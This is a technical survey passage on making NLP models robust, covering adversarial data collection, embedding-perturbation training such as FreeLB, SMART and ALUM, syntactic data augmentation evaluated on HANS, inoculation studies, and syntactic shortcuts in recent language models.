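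Wallace and colleagues expect that many rounds on many passages would produce broader gains. Their experiment can't rule this out, but it suggests that many examples would be needed. The final models had about 700 examples for each passage. At that rate, the 10,000 passages in the question-answering study would need seven million. Covering more passages might well require far fewer examples for each, but the smaller study gives no way to estimate how many.

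Results may also be poor because workers learn the peculiarities of one model. Adversarial NLI offers some support for this. Before RoBERTa had trained on the third round, it scored 20.4% on that round's test, while BERT, with nearly the same training data, scored 33.4%. The workers had found errors particular to RoBERTa. But they had faced a group of RoBERTa models with different random seeds, so the errors were common to that type of model rather than specific to a single copy.

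However, overfitting to one target model does not explain the losses in question answering. After training on questions that workers wrote to fool BERT, RoBERTa did worse on outside datasets of ordinary questions but better on test sets written against other models. In the twenty-round study, the data also helped ALBERT, which was not used to collect it. ALBERT reached 85.8% with data written against RoBERTa as it changed over the rounds, and 83.1% with ordinary data. Its advantage was smaller than RoBERTa's, so part of the benefit was specific to the target. Nie and colleagues proposed using several types of model as targets at once, which would test this more directly.

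Generating adversarial questions by machine could make a larger collection affordable. *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation* (2021) starts from a small set that people wrote. A series of programs selects new passages, picks possible answers, writes questions in the same style, and removes or relabels the bad ones. Training on these synthetic questions raised the F1 score, which gives credit for partly correct answers, by 3.7 points on an adversarial test set. When people tried to fool this model, they succeeded 8.8% of the time, compared with 17.6% for a model trained without the synthetic data.

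Results also improved on nine of the twelve MRQA datasets. This is the best result for adversarial data on questions that nobody wrote to fool a model. It appears to conflict with the randomised study, in which Kaushik and colleagues compared equal numbers of adversarial and standard questions. Here the comparison is between a model with a large amount of additional data and one without it, and the added questions also cover new passages. RoBERTa also gained on the same twelve datasets from 11,300 standard questions, so the improvement could come from the quantity and range of the synthetic questions as much as from their adversarial style.

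## What do small perturbations of word embeddings improve?

A program that attacks text has to try replacement words one by one because words are discrete. The gradient of the loss gives the direction of change in the input that raises the loss fastest, but a small step in that direction does not lead to another word. Embeddings, the vectors that represent words inside a model, can be changed in small steps. *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification* (Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow, 2016) therefore applied adversarial training to embeddings instead of words. The search then needs only a few gradient steps, but the shifted vectors it produces do not correspond to any text.

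### The search for the worst small change

Training of this kind has two nested parts. An inner search looks for the perturbation δ that raises the loss the most, and an outer step changes the model's parameters θ to lower the loss at that point:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\ \ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here *x* stands for the embeddings of all the words in the input, and ε limits the length of δ, so the search stays inside a small ball around the original. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a neural network. Programs approximate it with projected gradient ascent, which the literature usually calls projected gradient descent (PGD):

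$$\delta_{t+1}=\Pi_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\left(\delta_t+\alpha\,\frac{g(\delta_t)}{\|g(\delta_t)\|}\right)$$

The gradient *g* points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, α is the step size, and the projection Π scales any δ outside the ball back to its surface.

As a toy example of one round, suppose a text consists of a single word with the embedding (0.2, 0.1). The model multiplies the two numbers by the weights 3 and 4 and adds the results, which gives a score *s* of 1. It assigns the correct label a probability of 1/(1 + e^−*s*), or 0.73, so the loss is 0.31. The radius of the ball and the length of the step are both 0.1.

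1. Random start: the program draws δ = (0.06, −0.045). The score stays at 1, because 3 × 0.06 and 4 × 0.045 cancel out.
2. Gradient step: the loss rises fastest in the direction (−0.6, −0.8). A step of 0.1 leads to δ = (0, −0.125).
3. Projection: this δ has a length of 0.125, which is too long. Multiplying it by 0.8 gives (0, −0.1).
4. Update: the shifted embedding is (0.2, 0), with a score of 0.6, a probability of 0.65 and a loss of 0.44. The training program now adjusts the weights to lower this loss. With a learning rate of 1, they change from 3 and 4 to 3.07 and 4.

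The highest loss in the ball is 0.47, so a single step came close to the maximum. The random start had no effect on the loss because it happened to be perpendicular to the gradient. Real embeddings have so many dimensions that almost every random vector is nearly perpendicular to the gradient. For this reason, Miyato and colleagues argue that training with random noise is much weaker than training with a directed perturbation.

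### Two ways to use the perturbed input

The example used true-label training, in which the perturbed input keeps its original label and the model learns to predict it. The alternative is a smoothness penalty. The model trains on the unperturbed input as usual, and the penalty applies when a small perturbation changes its prediction:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\ell\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)+\mu\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}D\big(f_\theta(x),\,f_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

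This is a consistency loss in which the altered copy is the worst one the search can find. *D* is often the KL divergence summed over both directions. In the toy example, the predictions of 0.73 and 0.65 give a penalty of 0.03. The penalty ignores the label, so a wrong label cannot distort it. The search needs the random start because, without a perturbation, the two predictions are identical and the gradient of *D* is zero.

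*FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) proposed an efficient form of true-label training. The backward pass that computes the gradient for δ can also compute the gradient for the model's parameters with almost no extra computation. Standard PGD training ignores the parameter gradients from the intermediate steps, while FreeLB averages them and updates the model once. With three steps, FreeLB needs three forward and three backward passes per update, while ordinary training needs one of each.

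*SMART* (Jiang, He and colleagues, 2019) used the smoothness penalty with a single search step and added a second penalty, which keeps the model's predictions close to those of a running average of its earlier versions. *Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) dropped the second penalty and applied the smoothness penalty mainly during pre-training. This method, ALUM, adds two forward passes and one backward pass to each update, so each update takes about 1.5 times as long. SMART needs the same passes for its smoothness penalty, plus a forward pass through the averaged model.

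### The two designs in one dimension

Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models*, compared the designs on a problem simple enough to solve on paper. The data follow *y* = θ*x* plus noise, and the perturbation δ is a fixed number. Ordinary least squares, true-label training and the smoothness penalty then give these estimates of θ:

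$$\hat\theta_{\text{ordinary}}=\frac{\sum x_iy_i}{\sum x_i^2}\qquad \hat\theta_{\text{label}}=\frac{\sum (2x_iy_i+\delta y_i)}{\sum \big(x_i^2+(x_i+\delta)^2\big)}\qquad \hat\theta_{\text{smooth}}=\frac{\sum x_iy_i}{\sum (x_i^2+\delta^2)}$$

The smoothness penalty adds δ² to each term of the denominator only, which shrinks the estimate towards zero. This is ridge regression. In true-label training, δ appears in both the numerator and the denominator, and Altinisik and colleagues infer that its effects largely cancel, leaving the estimate closer to the ordinary one.

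That holds only for some data. With δ = 0.1 and two points at (1, 0.5) and (−1, −0.5), the ordinary estimate is 0.5, true-label training gives 0.4975 and the smoothness penalty gives 0.495. If both points are at (1, 0.5), the ordinary estimate is still 0.5, but true-label training gives 0.475 and the smoothness penalty is closer, at 0.495. Under these formulas, neither design is always closer to the ordinary estimate.

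Altinisik and colleagues also ran a simulation with a true θ of 0.5, training a single neuron 25 times at each of two noise levels. Estimates from true-label training varied less between runs at both levels, but those from the smoothness penalty were closer to 0.5 when the noise was high. They treat low variation as a sign of robustness and predict that true-label training will resist attacks better. In their experiments with BERT, attacks did succeed less often against models trained this way, but a single neuron is weak evidence for a claim about language models.

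### Gains on ordinary test data

All three methods improved scores on GLUE, a collection of nine language-understanding tasks that includes MNLI. The table gives results for RoBERTa-large on development data, in per cent. RTE is a small NLI dataset. In CoLA, the model judges whether a sentence is acceptable English, and the score is a correlation multiplied by 100. For ALUM, only the pre-training was adversarial.

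| Task | Training examples | Ordinary | FreeLB | SMART | ALUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 393,000 | 90.2 | 90.6 | 91.1 | 90.9 |
| Quora question pairs | 364,000 | 92.2 | 92.6 | 92.4 | 92.2 |
| SST-2 | 67,000 | 96.4 | 96.8 | 96.9 | 96.6 |
| CoLA | 8,500 | 68.0 | 71.1 | 70.6 | 68.2 |
| RTE | 2,500 | 86.6 | 88.1 | 92.0 | 87.3 |

These in-distribution gains are under one point on the large datasets and bigger on the small ones, where overfitting is a greater danger. Small datasets also give noisier scores. Zhu and colleagues measured a standard deviation of 1.7 points across five ordinary runs on RTE. SMART's 92.0% on RTE fell to 87.9% on GLUE's hidden test set, where an ensemble of ordinary RoBERTa models scored 88.2%. FreeLB raised the overall score on the hidden test sets from 78.3 to 79.4 for BERT-base and from 88.5 to 88.8 for an ensemble of RoBERTa-large models.

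Fine-tuning usually includes dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. Part of FreeLB's gain comes from keeping the same parts switched off across search steps, because otherwise each step attacks a slightly different network. Doing so raised FreeLB's median on RTE from 87.1% to 88.1%, compared with 85.6% for ordinary training in the same experiments.

The perturbations also account for only part of SMART's gain. Jiang and colleagues removed each of SMART's two penalties in turn on BERT-base. On RTE, accuracy was 63.5% with ordinary training and 71.2% with both penalties. It still reached 70.8% without the smoothness penalty, which uses the perturbations, so the running-average penalty alone produced nearly all of the improvement. The smoothness penalty mattered more on MNLI, where removing it lowered accuracy from 85.6% to 84.8%, close to the 84.5% of ordinary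 training.

These gains may not even require a search for the worst direction. Aghajanyan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2020), in *Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse*, kept a smoothness penalty but replaced the search with random noise. Their method, R3F, needs one extra forward pass and no extra backward pass. The best of ten runs with RoBERTa-large scored 91.1% on MNLI, 97.0% on SST-2 and 71.2 on CoLA, about the same as FreeLB and SMART or slightly better. Aghajanyan and colleagues also improved the ordinary baseline by training for longer and correcting the optimiser, which raised its median on MNLI from 90.2% to 90.8%, almost level with SMART's 90.85%, while R3F reached 91.1%.

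Miyato and colleagues had found the opposite with an LSTM, an older type of network, on IMDb reviews. Every version of adversarial training beat random noise, and the smoothness penalty cut the error rate from 7.39% to 5.91%. The two studies differ in model, pre-training and tuning, so we can't tell from them why the direction of the perturbation mattered in only one.

Aghajanyan and colleagues suggest that smoothing helps because it limits how much general knowledge fine-tuning destroys. To test this, they fine-tuned RoBERTa on SST-2, froze it and trained one simple layer on top for each of six other GLUE tasks. Ordinary fine-tuning did worst on all six. SMART did better, and versions of the noise method did best. This benefit is what one would expect from a regulariser and is unrelated to adversaries.

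### Adversarial and out-of-domain tests

SMART raised BERT-base from 84.4% to 86.0% on MNLI's unfamiliar genres and from 84.5% to 85.6% on the familiar ones, which Jiang and colleagues take as evidence that it helps with domain shift. The evidence is weak, because BERT-base did almost as well on the unfamiliar genres as on the familiar ones without SMART. FreeLB also improved results on GLUE's diagnostic set, a collection of NLI pairs that experts wrote to cover particular linguistic phenomena. The score, again a correlation, rose from 34.2 to 36.9 for BERT-base and from 48.7 to 50.1 for RoBERTa.

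On Adversarial NLI, SMART raised RoBERTa-large's accuracy from 53.7% to 57.1%. The training data included Adversarial NLI's own training set, so the test was adversarial but in-distribution. Nearly all of the gain came from the third round, where accuracy rose from 44.4% to 50.3%, while on the first round it fell from 73.8% to 72.4%. Liu and colleagues report that ALUM raised accuracy on the same test by 7.3 points, from 49.7% to 57.0%, but their baseline is lower than the 53.7% that Jiang and colleagues report for the same model. Measured against the higher baseline, ALUM's gain would be 3.3 points, about the same as SMART's.

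ALUM's most convincing results come from an experiment that controlled for training time. Liu and colleagues pre-trained BERT-base on Wikipedia for a million steps, adding the smoothness penalty for the second half, and then fine-tuned it in the ordinary way. For comparison, they trained another BERT without the penalty for 1.6 million steps, which took about as long. SQuAD is a dataset of questions about Wikipedia passages. Adversarial SQuAD adds to each passage a sentence that resembles an answer to the question but isn't one.

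| Test | Ordinary | Ordinary, same time as ALUM | ALUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 1.1 (F1) | 88.5 | 89.6 | 90.8 |
| MNLI, familiar genres | 84.5 | 85.0 | 85.8 |
| MNLI, new genres | 84.4 | 84.8 | 86.1 |
| Adversarial SQuAD (F1) | 54.0 | 56.2 | 60.4 |
| Adversarial NLI | 47.4 | 47.8 | 50.1 |

Compared with ordinary training of the same length, ALUM gained 1.2 points on SQuAD and 4.2 on its adversarial version. It improved results on inputs that the fine-tuning data did not contain, without changing any words in the training text. But the gain came from altering the pre-training, which takes far more computation than fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues' run took ten days on 16 graphics processors. Most developers who fine-tune a model cannot repeat that step, and the results do not show how much of the gain the same penalty would bring in fine-tuning alone.

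### Do the perturbations protect against changed words?

Miyato and colleagues did not expect small perturbations of word embeddings to defend a model against attacks, because a perturbed embedding does not correspond to any real word and an attacker who can only submit text cannot change the embeddings directly. They proposed their method only as a regulariser. Zhu and colleagues, by contrast, call their adversary "strictly stronger" than one that edits text, because it can move embeddings in ways that no text could. That is true only if the allowed perturbations are large enough to reach the embeddings of the substitute words. Zhu and colleagues tested robustness only against further perturbations of embeddings, so their results cannot show whether their method also protects against edits to the text.

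In *Searching for an Effective Defender*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2021) trained BERT with perturbation balls of different sizes on AG News, a dataset for sorting news articles by topic. They then attacked the trained models with TextFooler, allowing it to change at most 30% of an article's words. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Radius of the ball | PGD, clean text | PGD, under attack | FreeLB, clean text | FreeLB, under attack |
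|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 94.9 | 21.8 | 95.4 | 30.5 |
| 0.1 | 95.3 | 43.6 | 95.5 | 36.1 |
| 1 | 95.2 | 45.2 | 94.9 | 45.8 |

Ordinary BERT scored 94.5% on clean text and 19.1% under attack. When perturbations were limited to a radius of 0.01, PGD training offered almost no protection. At a radius of 1, PGD and FreeLB both more than doubled the ordinary model's accuracy under attack and slightly raised clean accuracy. A radius of 1 has the same effect as no limit, because the search takes too few steps to reach it. With no limit and 30 steps, FreeLB reached 51.5% under attack, but longer searches gave worse results.

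Miyato and colleagues' argument therefore doesn't hold in general. Perturbed vectors can protect a model without matching real words, because a model that gives the same answer throughout a large region will also give it for any synonym whose embedding lies there. Li, Xu and colleagues similarly suggest that a longer search helps because it explores more of the space around each example. How much protection this gives depends on the attack. Against BERT-Attack, enlarging the ball of allowed perturbations lowered FreeLB's accuracy slightly, from 43.6% to 42.5%, though both figures are well above ordinary BERT's 27.2%.

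Published results are also hard to compare because the size of the ball varies between papers. Li, Xu and colleagues describe 0.01 as a typical radius, whereas *Hybrid Adversarial Defence for Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2026), which uses FreeLB as a baseline, sets it between 0.15 and 0.6. A weak result for FreeLB may therefore be due to a small radius.

Results on a broader set of attacks are less encouraging. For *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) applied 14 attack methods to five GLUE tasks and had people remove examples whose labels no longer fitted. On the remaining examples, ordinary RoBERTa-large averaged 50.2%, compared with 50.5% for FreeLB and 53.7% for SMART. With BERT, SMART scored 30.3%, below the 33.7% of ordinary BERT-large. *Adversarial GLUE* is a fixed set of examples that had fooled ordinary BERT and RoBERTa models, so even the small gains with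 RoBERTa may overstate the benefit of these methods. *InfoBERT* (2020), by contrast, reports that FreeLB improves robustness by a large margin.

FreeLB and SMART did well on different kinds of example. Averaged over five kinds of word-level change, including synonyms and misspellings, RoBERTa scored 56.0%, FreeLB 52.3% and SMART 62.0%. On four sets that people wrote directly or generated from handwritten templates and rules, RoBERTa averaged 29.5%, FreeLB 46.1% and SMART 28.7%. Some of these sets are tiny, and FreeLB's lead of 30 points on the examples from Adversarial SQuAD amounts to 17 of 57 questions. SMART's gain on word changes is hard to explain by the size of its perturbations, because Jiang and colleagues let each number in an embedding move by only 0.00001.

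## Can a few hundred sentences teach a model to use syntax?

Training on perturbed embeddings teaches a model to keep its answer when its input changes slightly. A model that treats "The lawyer saw the actor" and "The actor saw the lawyer" as equivalent needs to learn when to change its answer instead. Min and colleagues investigated why BERT, fine-tuned on MNLI, usually misses such differences, and whether adding a small number of sentences to the training data could correct this.

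### Two explanations for the failure

One possibility is the representational inadequacy hypothesis, that pre-training never gave BERT the syntactic knowledge it needs. Another is the missed connection hypothesis, that BERT represents who saw whom but doesn't use this information when labeling sentence pairs, because MNLI has so few examples in which it matters. Each hypothesis could be right about some constructions.

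The two hypotheses predict different effects of augmentation. If BERT's pretrained representations lack syntactic information, fine-tuning has to teach every construction from scratch, which would take many examples, and learning one construction would do little for the others. If the representations already contain that information, a few examples of a single construction could be enough to show that word order matters, and accuracy should rise on other constructions too.

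### Inverted and passive sentences

Min and colleagues took MNLI sentences with a subject, a verb and an object, and used a program to change them in one of two ways. Inversion swaps the subject and the object, which usually changes the meaning. Passivisation makes the sentence passive, which keeps the meaning unless the program also swaps the two nouns.

The program also had two ways of turning a changed sentence into a training pair. One MNLI example has the premise "There are 16 El Grecos in this small collection" and the hypothesis "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos". The original-premise strategy keeps the premise and inverts the hypothesis, giving "16 El Grecos contain this small collection". The transformed-hypothesis strategy uses the original hypothesis as the new premise and its inverted version as the new hypothesis, so the two sentences have almost the same words.

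Each strategy produced sets of 101, 405 and 1,215 examples, and Min and colleagues added one set at a time to MNLI before fine-tuning BERT-base. Even the largest set is about 0.3% of MNLI's size. HANS scores vary widely between random seeds, so they trained five models per set, 15 for the best strategy and 100 without augmentation. But all runs with a given set used the same added sentences, so the results don't show how much the scores depend on which sentences the program selected.

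The table gives mean accuracy (%) on the HANS pairs whose hypothesis reuses the premise's words but does not follow from it. Without augmentation, BERT scored 28%.

| Added examples | 101 | 405 | 1,215 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inversion, original premise | 7 | 40 | 44 |
| Inversion, transformed hypothesis | 46 | 71 | 73 |
| Passivisation, original premise | 23 | 35 | 54 |
| Passivisation, transformed hypothesis | 41 | 43 | 31 |
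| Both changes, transformed hypothesis | 32 | 64 | 71 |
| Shuffled words, random labels | 26 | 19 | 35 |

Accuracy on MNLI stayed at 84% for every set in the table. Inversion with a transformed hypothesis was clearly the best strategy, and 405 examples worked nearly as well as 1,215.

This is probably because these pairs directly contradict the word-overlap rule. If every inverted pair counts as another exception alongside MNLI's 261, adding 405 pairs lowers the rule's accuracy on the training data from 89% to 76%, and adding 1,215 lowers it to 59%. Under the original-premise strategy, the hypothesis often contains words that the premise lacks, so the rule doesn't apply and the pair isn't evidence against it. The same is true of passivisation, which adds words such as "is" and "by".

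In the shuffled-word control, Min and colleagues scrambled the words of both premise and hypothesis and assigned a label at random, to test whether this could teach a model that nothing follows when word order is ignored. Adding these examples made no reliable difference, and the researchers concluded that added examples have to be syntactically informed. The control doesn't fully support that conclusion. Scrambling an ordinary MNLI pair leaves the hypothesis with words that are missing from the premise, so these examples didn't contradict the overlap rule either. A stricter control would use neutral-labeled pairs in which the premise and hypothesis contain the same words, in an order that carries no information.

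### Gains on other constructions, and their cost

Better evidence comes from the constructions that Min and colleagues did not add to the training data. The table compares BERT without augmentation and with the largest set of inverted pairs. The last column averages the accuracies on non-entailed and entailed pairs, so a model that always gives the same answer would score 50%.

| Construction | Not entailed | Entailed | Average |
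|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrases | 41 → 89 | 100 → 86 | 70.5 → 87.5 |
| Relative clauses | 33 → 83 | 99 → 89 | 66 → 86 |
| Conjunctions | 45 → 81 | 83 → 66 | 64 → 73.5 |
| Passives | 1 → 13 | 100 → 67 | 50.5 → 40 |

None of the added examples was meant to teach relative clauses, yet BERT learned to reject most false conclusions drawn from sentences containing them. For example, "The actors called the banker who the tourists saw" does not imply that the banker called the tourists. A few hundred inverted sentences contain far too little information to teach English relative clauses, so BERT must have known much of this already. This strongly supports the missed connection hypothesis.

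However, accuracy fell from 96% to 77% across the entailed word-overlap pairs, where the shortcut gives the right answer. Some of the gain on non-entailed pairs must therefore come from a general shift towards answering "not entailed". But such a shift could not have raised the average of the two accuracies by the 17 and 20 points seen with prepositional phrases and relative clauses.

Passives are the exception, since even direct training on passivised sentences left accuracy on the non-entailed passives at 1%. Min and colleagues suggest that BERT's pre-training may not have given it a strong representation of passives, which would make this a case of representational inadequacy.

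For passives, BERT seems to have learned from the augmentation that reversed nouns mean no entailment, a crude rule that fits every inverted training pair. It accepted 87% of the false conclusions, which keep the nouns in order, such as inferring "The senators helped the managers" from "The senators were helped by the managers". It accepted only 67% of the true conclusions, which reverse the nouns, such as inferring "The tourists supported the authors" from "The authors were supported by the tourists". Its average accuracy on passives fell below chance.

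BERT did not apply that rule everywhere. "The judges saw the athlete" follows from "The athlete who the judges saw called the manager", although the nouns change places. On pairs like this, accuracy fell from 98% to 76%, but applying the rule every time would have brought it close to zero. The added sentences appear to have led BERT both to use its knowledge of relative clauses and to pick up a new shortcut for passives.

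The gains were small on the two narrower versions of the overlap rule in HANS. One version assumes that a premise entails any unbroken string of its words, so that "The managers near the scientist shouted" would entail "The scientist shouted". Accuracy on non-entailed pairs of this kind rose from 5% to 23%. Most of that gain came from a single construction, "The managers heard the secretary resigned", which does not entail "The managers heard the secretary"; accuracy on it rose from 2% to 50%. The other version assumes that a premise entails every clause within it, and accuracy on its non-entailed pairs rose only from 13% to 18%. BERT's overall HANS score therefore rose only from 57% to 62%.

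### Inoculation: the phenomenon or the look of the examples?

A model that improves on a challenge set after training on similar examples may have learned the phenomenon or only what the examples look like. In *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019) proposed studying this by taking a model already trained on the original dataset, training it further on a small number of challenge examples, and testing it on both the original and challenge sets. Training stops when accuracy on the original development data no longer improves. They applied the method to networks that predate BERT.

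| After the extra training | Suggested cause of the failure | Where it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge score recovers, original score holds | Too little variety in the original training data | Word overlap, negation |
| Neither score changes much | A weakness of the model | Spelling errors, length mismatch |
| Original score falls | Challenge set conflicts with the original data or is too narrow | Numerical reasoning, Adversarial SQuAD |

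The word-overlap examples in this test are MNLI pairs with "and true is true" added to the hypothesis, which makes them cruder than those in HANS. Fine-tuning ESIM on 100 of them closed over 90% of the gap between its original and challenge scores.

Closing the gap doesn't show that the model has acquired a skill. One hundred examples also closed the whole gap on the numerical reasoning set, but no network learns arithmetic from so few sentences. Liu, Schwartz and Smith found that three simple rules score over 80% on that set. In 35% of its examples, the hypothesis contains "more than" or "less than", and 95% of those examples are neutral. On Adversarial SQuAD, where the misleading sentence always comes last, a model can improve by ignoring the last sentence.

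Later work found a similar trade-off. *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) gave RoBERTa-large 100 to 300 altered examples from a task that involves judging statements about tables. Accuracy rose on the altered test sets and fell on the original ones.

The test examples have to differ from the added ones to show whether a model has learned a skill or a surface pattern. Min and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which training on HANS examples helped on another word-overlap test, but only for sentences about as long as those in HANS. Their own added pairs come from MNLI text, while HANS comes from templates with a different vocabulary. The perfect score on subject-object swaps, up from 19%, could still reflect inoculation, since the added pairs have the same structure. The gains on relative clauses and prepositional phrases go beyond inoculation. The results on passives do not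 show a syntactic skill, because BERT learned only what an inverted pair looks like.

### Paraphrases with a chosen structure

Syntax-based augmentation can also preserve labels by giving a sentence a new structure but the same meaning. In *Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks*, Iyyer, Wieting and colleagues (2018) built a network called SCPN to do this. Its training data came from over 50 million sentence pairs, each matching an English sentence with an English translation of its Czech counterpart. A parser labelled each sentence's structure, and the network learned to turn one sentence in a pair into the other, given the other's structure.

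A user supplies only a template, which is the top two levels of a parse tree. One such template is a prepositional phrase followed by a comma, a subject and a verb phrase. A second network fills in the rest of the tree, and SCPN then generates the paraphrase. With this template, "there is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" becomes "in watching the child suffer, there is no pleasure". A filter removes paraphrases whose words or meaning differ too much from the original.

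Huang and Chang (2021), in *Generating Syntactically Controlled Paraphrases without Using Annotated Parallel Pairs*, removed the need for sentence pairs. Their model, SynPG, receives a sentence as an unordered collection of words together with its parse tree, and learns to put the words back in order. Given a different tree, it writes a paraphrase. This design discards the information that HANS tests, because the words "lawyer", "actor" and "saw" don't show who saw whom. Huang and Chang acknowledge this and rely on the model to infer the likelier order from its training text. That works for "children", "eat" and "apples", but not for the lawyer and the actor, since either could plausibly have seen the other.

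Both studies added paraphrases to the training data and then attacked the model with paraphrases from SCPN. An example counts as broken if at least one paraphrase makes the model err. The table gives percentages before and after augmentation. SICK is an NLI dataset, SST consists of film-review sentences, and MRPC tests paraphrase detection.

| Added paraphrases | Task | Original accuracy | Broken examples |
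|---|---|---|---|
| SCPN | SST | 83.1 → 83.0 | 41.8 → 31.4 |
| SCPN | SICK | 82.1 → 82.7 | 33.8 → 19.8 |
| SynPG | SST-2 | 91.9 → 88.9 | 46.7 → 39.6 |
| SynPG | MRPC | 84.1 → 80.1 | 52.8 → 35.5 |
| SynPG | RTE | 63.2 → 60.7 | 58.3 → 33.9 |

Adding paraphrases from SCPN to the training data made an LSTM harder to break without lowering its accuracy. But this is close to pure inoculation, because the attack used the same network and templates as the added data. Iyyer and colleagues say the result shows robustness only to those templates. Some of the broken examples were also not clear errors, since crowdworkers' labels matched the original label for only about 77% of the adversarial paraphrases.

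SynPG's results are a somewhat harder test, since one network generated the training paraphrases and another generated the attacks. Training on the first network's paraphrases still made models more robust to the second's attacks. However, accuracy on the original data fell by 2.5 to 4 points, which in Liu, Schwartz and Smith's scheme is a sign that the added examples conflict with the original ones. Poor paraphrases are a likely reason, since Huang and Chang added four per training example, and human raters judged that 24% of SynPG's sentences were not paraphrases and another 32% were ungrammatical. Neither study tested whether the models did better on human-written sentences with unusual structures.

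### Rules that change tense and mood

A hand-written grammar gives more control over what changes. *Linguistically-Informed Transformations (LIT)* (Li, Shengshuo and colleagues, 2020) used a detailed grammar of English that linguists developed over more than twenty years. The program parses a sentence into a formal representation of its meaning, alters that representation, and generates every sentence the grammar allows for the result. GPT-2 then selects the most natural one. The grammar could handle only about a fifth of the sentence pairs in SNLI and MNLI.

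Some changes keep the label, such as rewriting both sentences in the passive or as clefts ("It is Alice who is driving a car"). Others turn entailment or contradiction into neutral. For example, "Alice is driving a car" contradicts "Alice is playing piano", but under LIT's labelling rules, "Alice may be driving a car" does not. The table shows RoBERTa-large's accuracy on changed MNLI pairs, in per cent. The augmented training data contained only single changes, not combinations.

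| Change | New label | Trained on MNLI | With LIT examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| "May" added to the premise | neutral | 15.1 | 99.1 |
| Premise in the future, hypothesis in the past | neutral | 5.4 | 99.1 |
| Both sentences as clefts | unchanged | 85.2 | 89.8 |
| Both sentences in the passive | unchanged | 91.0 | 91.9 |
| Future and past, both as clefts | neutral | 6.2 | 76.1 |
| Future and past, both in the passive | neutral | 6.8 | 94.9 |

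Accuracy on the unchanged MNLI data hardly changed, going from 90.0% to 90.1% on familiar genres and from 90.3% to 89.8% on new ones. This fits the pattern that Liu, Schwartz and Smith attribute to gaps in the training data. MNLI had such a gap, since in the part that the grammar could parse, 0.6% of the sentences contained "may" in this sense and no pair combined the past with the future.

It is unclear what RoBERTa learned from the new examples. Every pair with "may" or mismatched tenses is labelled neutral, so the model only has to spot the word or the tenses. Li, Shengshuo and colleagues concede that it may have memorised this trick, and their check of the labels makes that more likely. Three experts looked at 100 changed pairs and agreed with the assigned label for 76% of those in which the label was supposed to change. For example, "Alice died" still contradicts "Alice will be eating",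 even though the tenses differ. RoBERTa agrees with the rule 99% of the time, which is more often than a competent reader would.

They take the results on combined changes as a sign that the model learned something systematic. But a model that relies on surface cues could still handle most combinations, since a passive sentence in the future tense still contains "will". Accuracy was lowest for clefts, where such a model would be expected to have trouble because they begin with "It is" and put the future tense in a later clause. The passive combination also has only 59 pairs.

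### Syntactic shortcuts in larger models

Larger models do better on HANS, but some still follow the overlap rule. Gao and colleagues report a baseline in which Llama 3.1 8B scored about 92% on MNLI and 98.9% on the entailed half of HANS, but 42.3% on the non-entailed half. Qwen 2.5 7B had almost the same scores. GPT-4o did better without any fine-tuning, scoring 82% on HANS as a whole in *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (Min, Yang and Wein, 2025), compared with 52% for the paper's fine-tuned BERT.

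The same study is further evidence that BERT's main problem isn't missing information. Min, Yang and Wein gave BERT a graph of each sentence's meaning, which states explicitly who does what to whom. Accuracy on HANS did not improve, whether the graph came with the sentence (47% to 49%) or replaced it (51%). Models given only the graphs predicted "entailment" for 98.3% of HANS. The graphs came from an automatic parser and contain errors, but the result fits the idea that MNLI does little to make a model use structure, even when the input makes it explicit.

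Two experiments on newer models also bear on whether a model has knowledge it doesn't use. Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in Inference*, tested Llama 3.1 and Mistral base models on several NLI datasets, including HANS. Accuracy was poor when the prompt contained no examples and rose sharply with one. One example can't teach syntax, but it can show the model the format of the task, so the gain is only weak evidence of unused knowledge. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) located the parts of Gemma 3 1B that link a word to a distant verb, as in "the banker who the tourists saw". Amplifying their output by half raised accuracy on HANS from 52.3% to 54.9%, which is consistent with unused knowledge but still close to chance.

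Models can also learn a different kind of syntactic shortcut, which links a prompt's grammatical pattern to its subject matter. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, describe a model that answers "France" both to "Where is Paris located?" and to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same sequence of parts of speech. To study the effect, they fine-tuned OLMo-2 models on 21,606 facts, using a single sentence pattern for each type of fact. The 13-billion-parameter model completed 94% of the facts correctly in their usual pattern and 40% in a pattern taken from another type. Replacing key words with their antonyms, which should have made the prompt wrong, left accuracy in the usual pattern at 93%.

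Shaib and colleagues found similar drops in models they had not trained. On a sentiment task, GPT-4o scored 69% with reworded versions of patterns it had handled correctly and 36% with reworded versions of other patterns. This evidence is weaker because they do not know whether GPT-4o trained on the dataset that supplied the patterns. They also sorted the patterns by whether the model had answered correctly, so any model that is sensitive to wording would show some difference between the two groups.

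Shaib and colleagues call for more syntactic variety within each subject area, but they did not test augmentation as a remedy. Adam Zewe of MIT News reports that they may do so in future work and may also test reasoning models. *Syntactic Blind Spots* (2025), which links errors in mathematics problems to complicated sentence structure, also proposes training on more varied syntax but does not test it.

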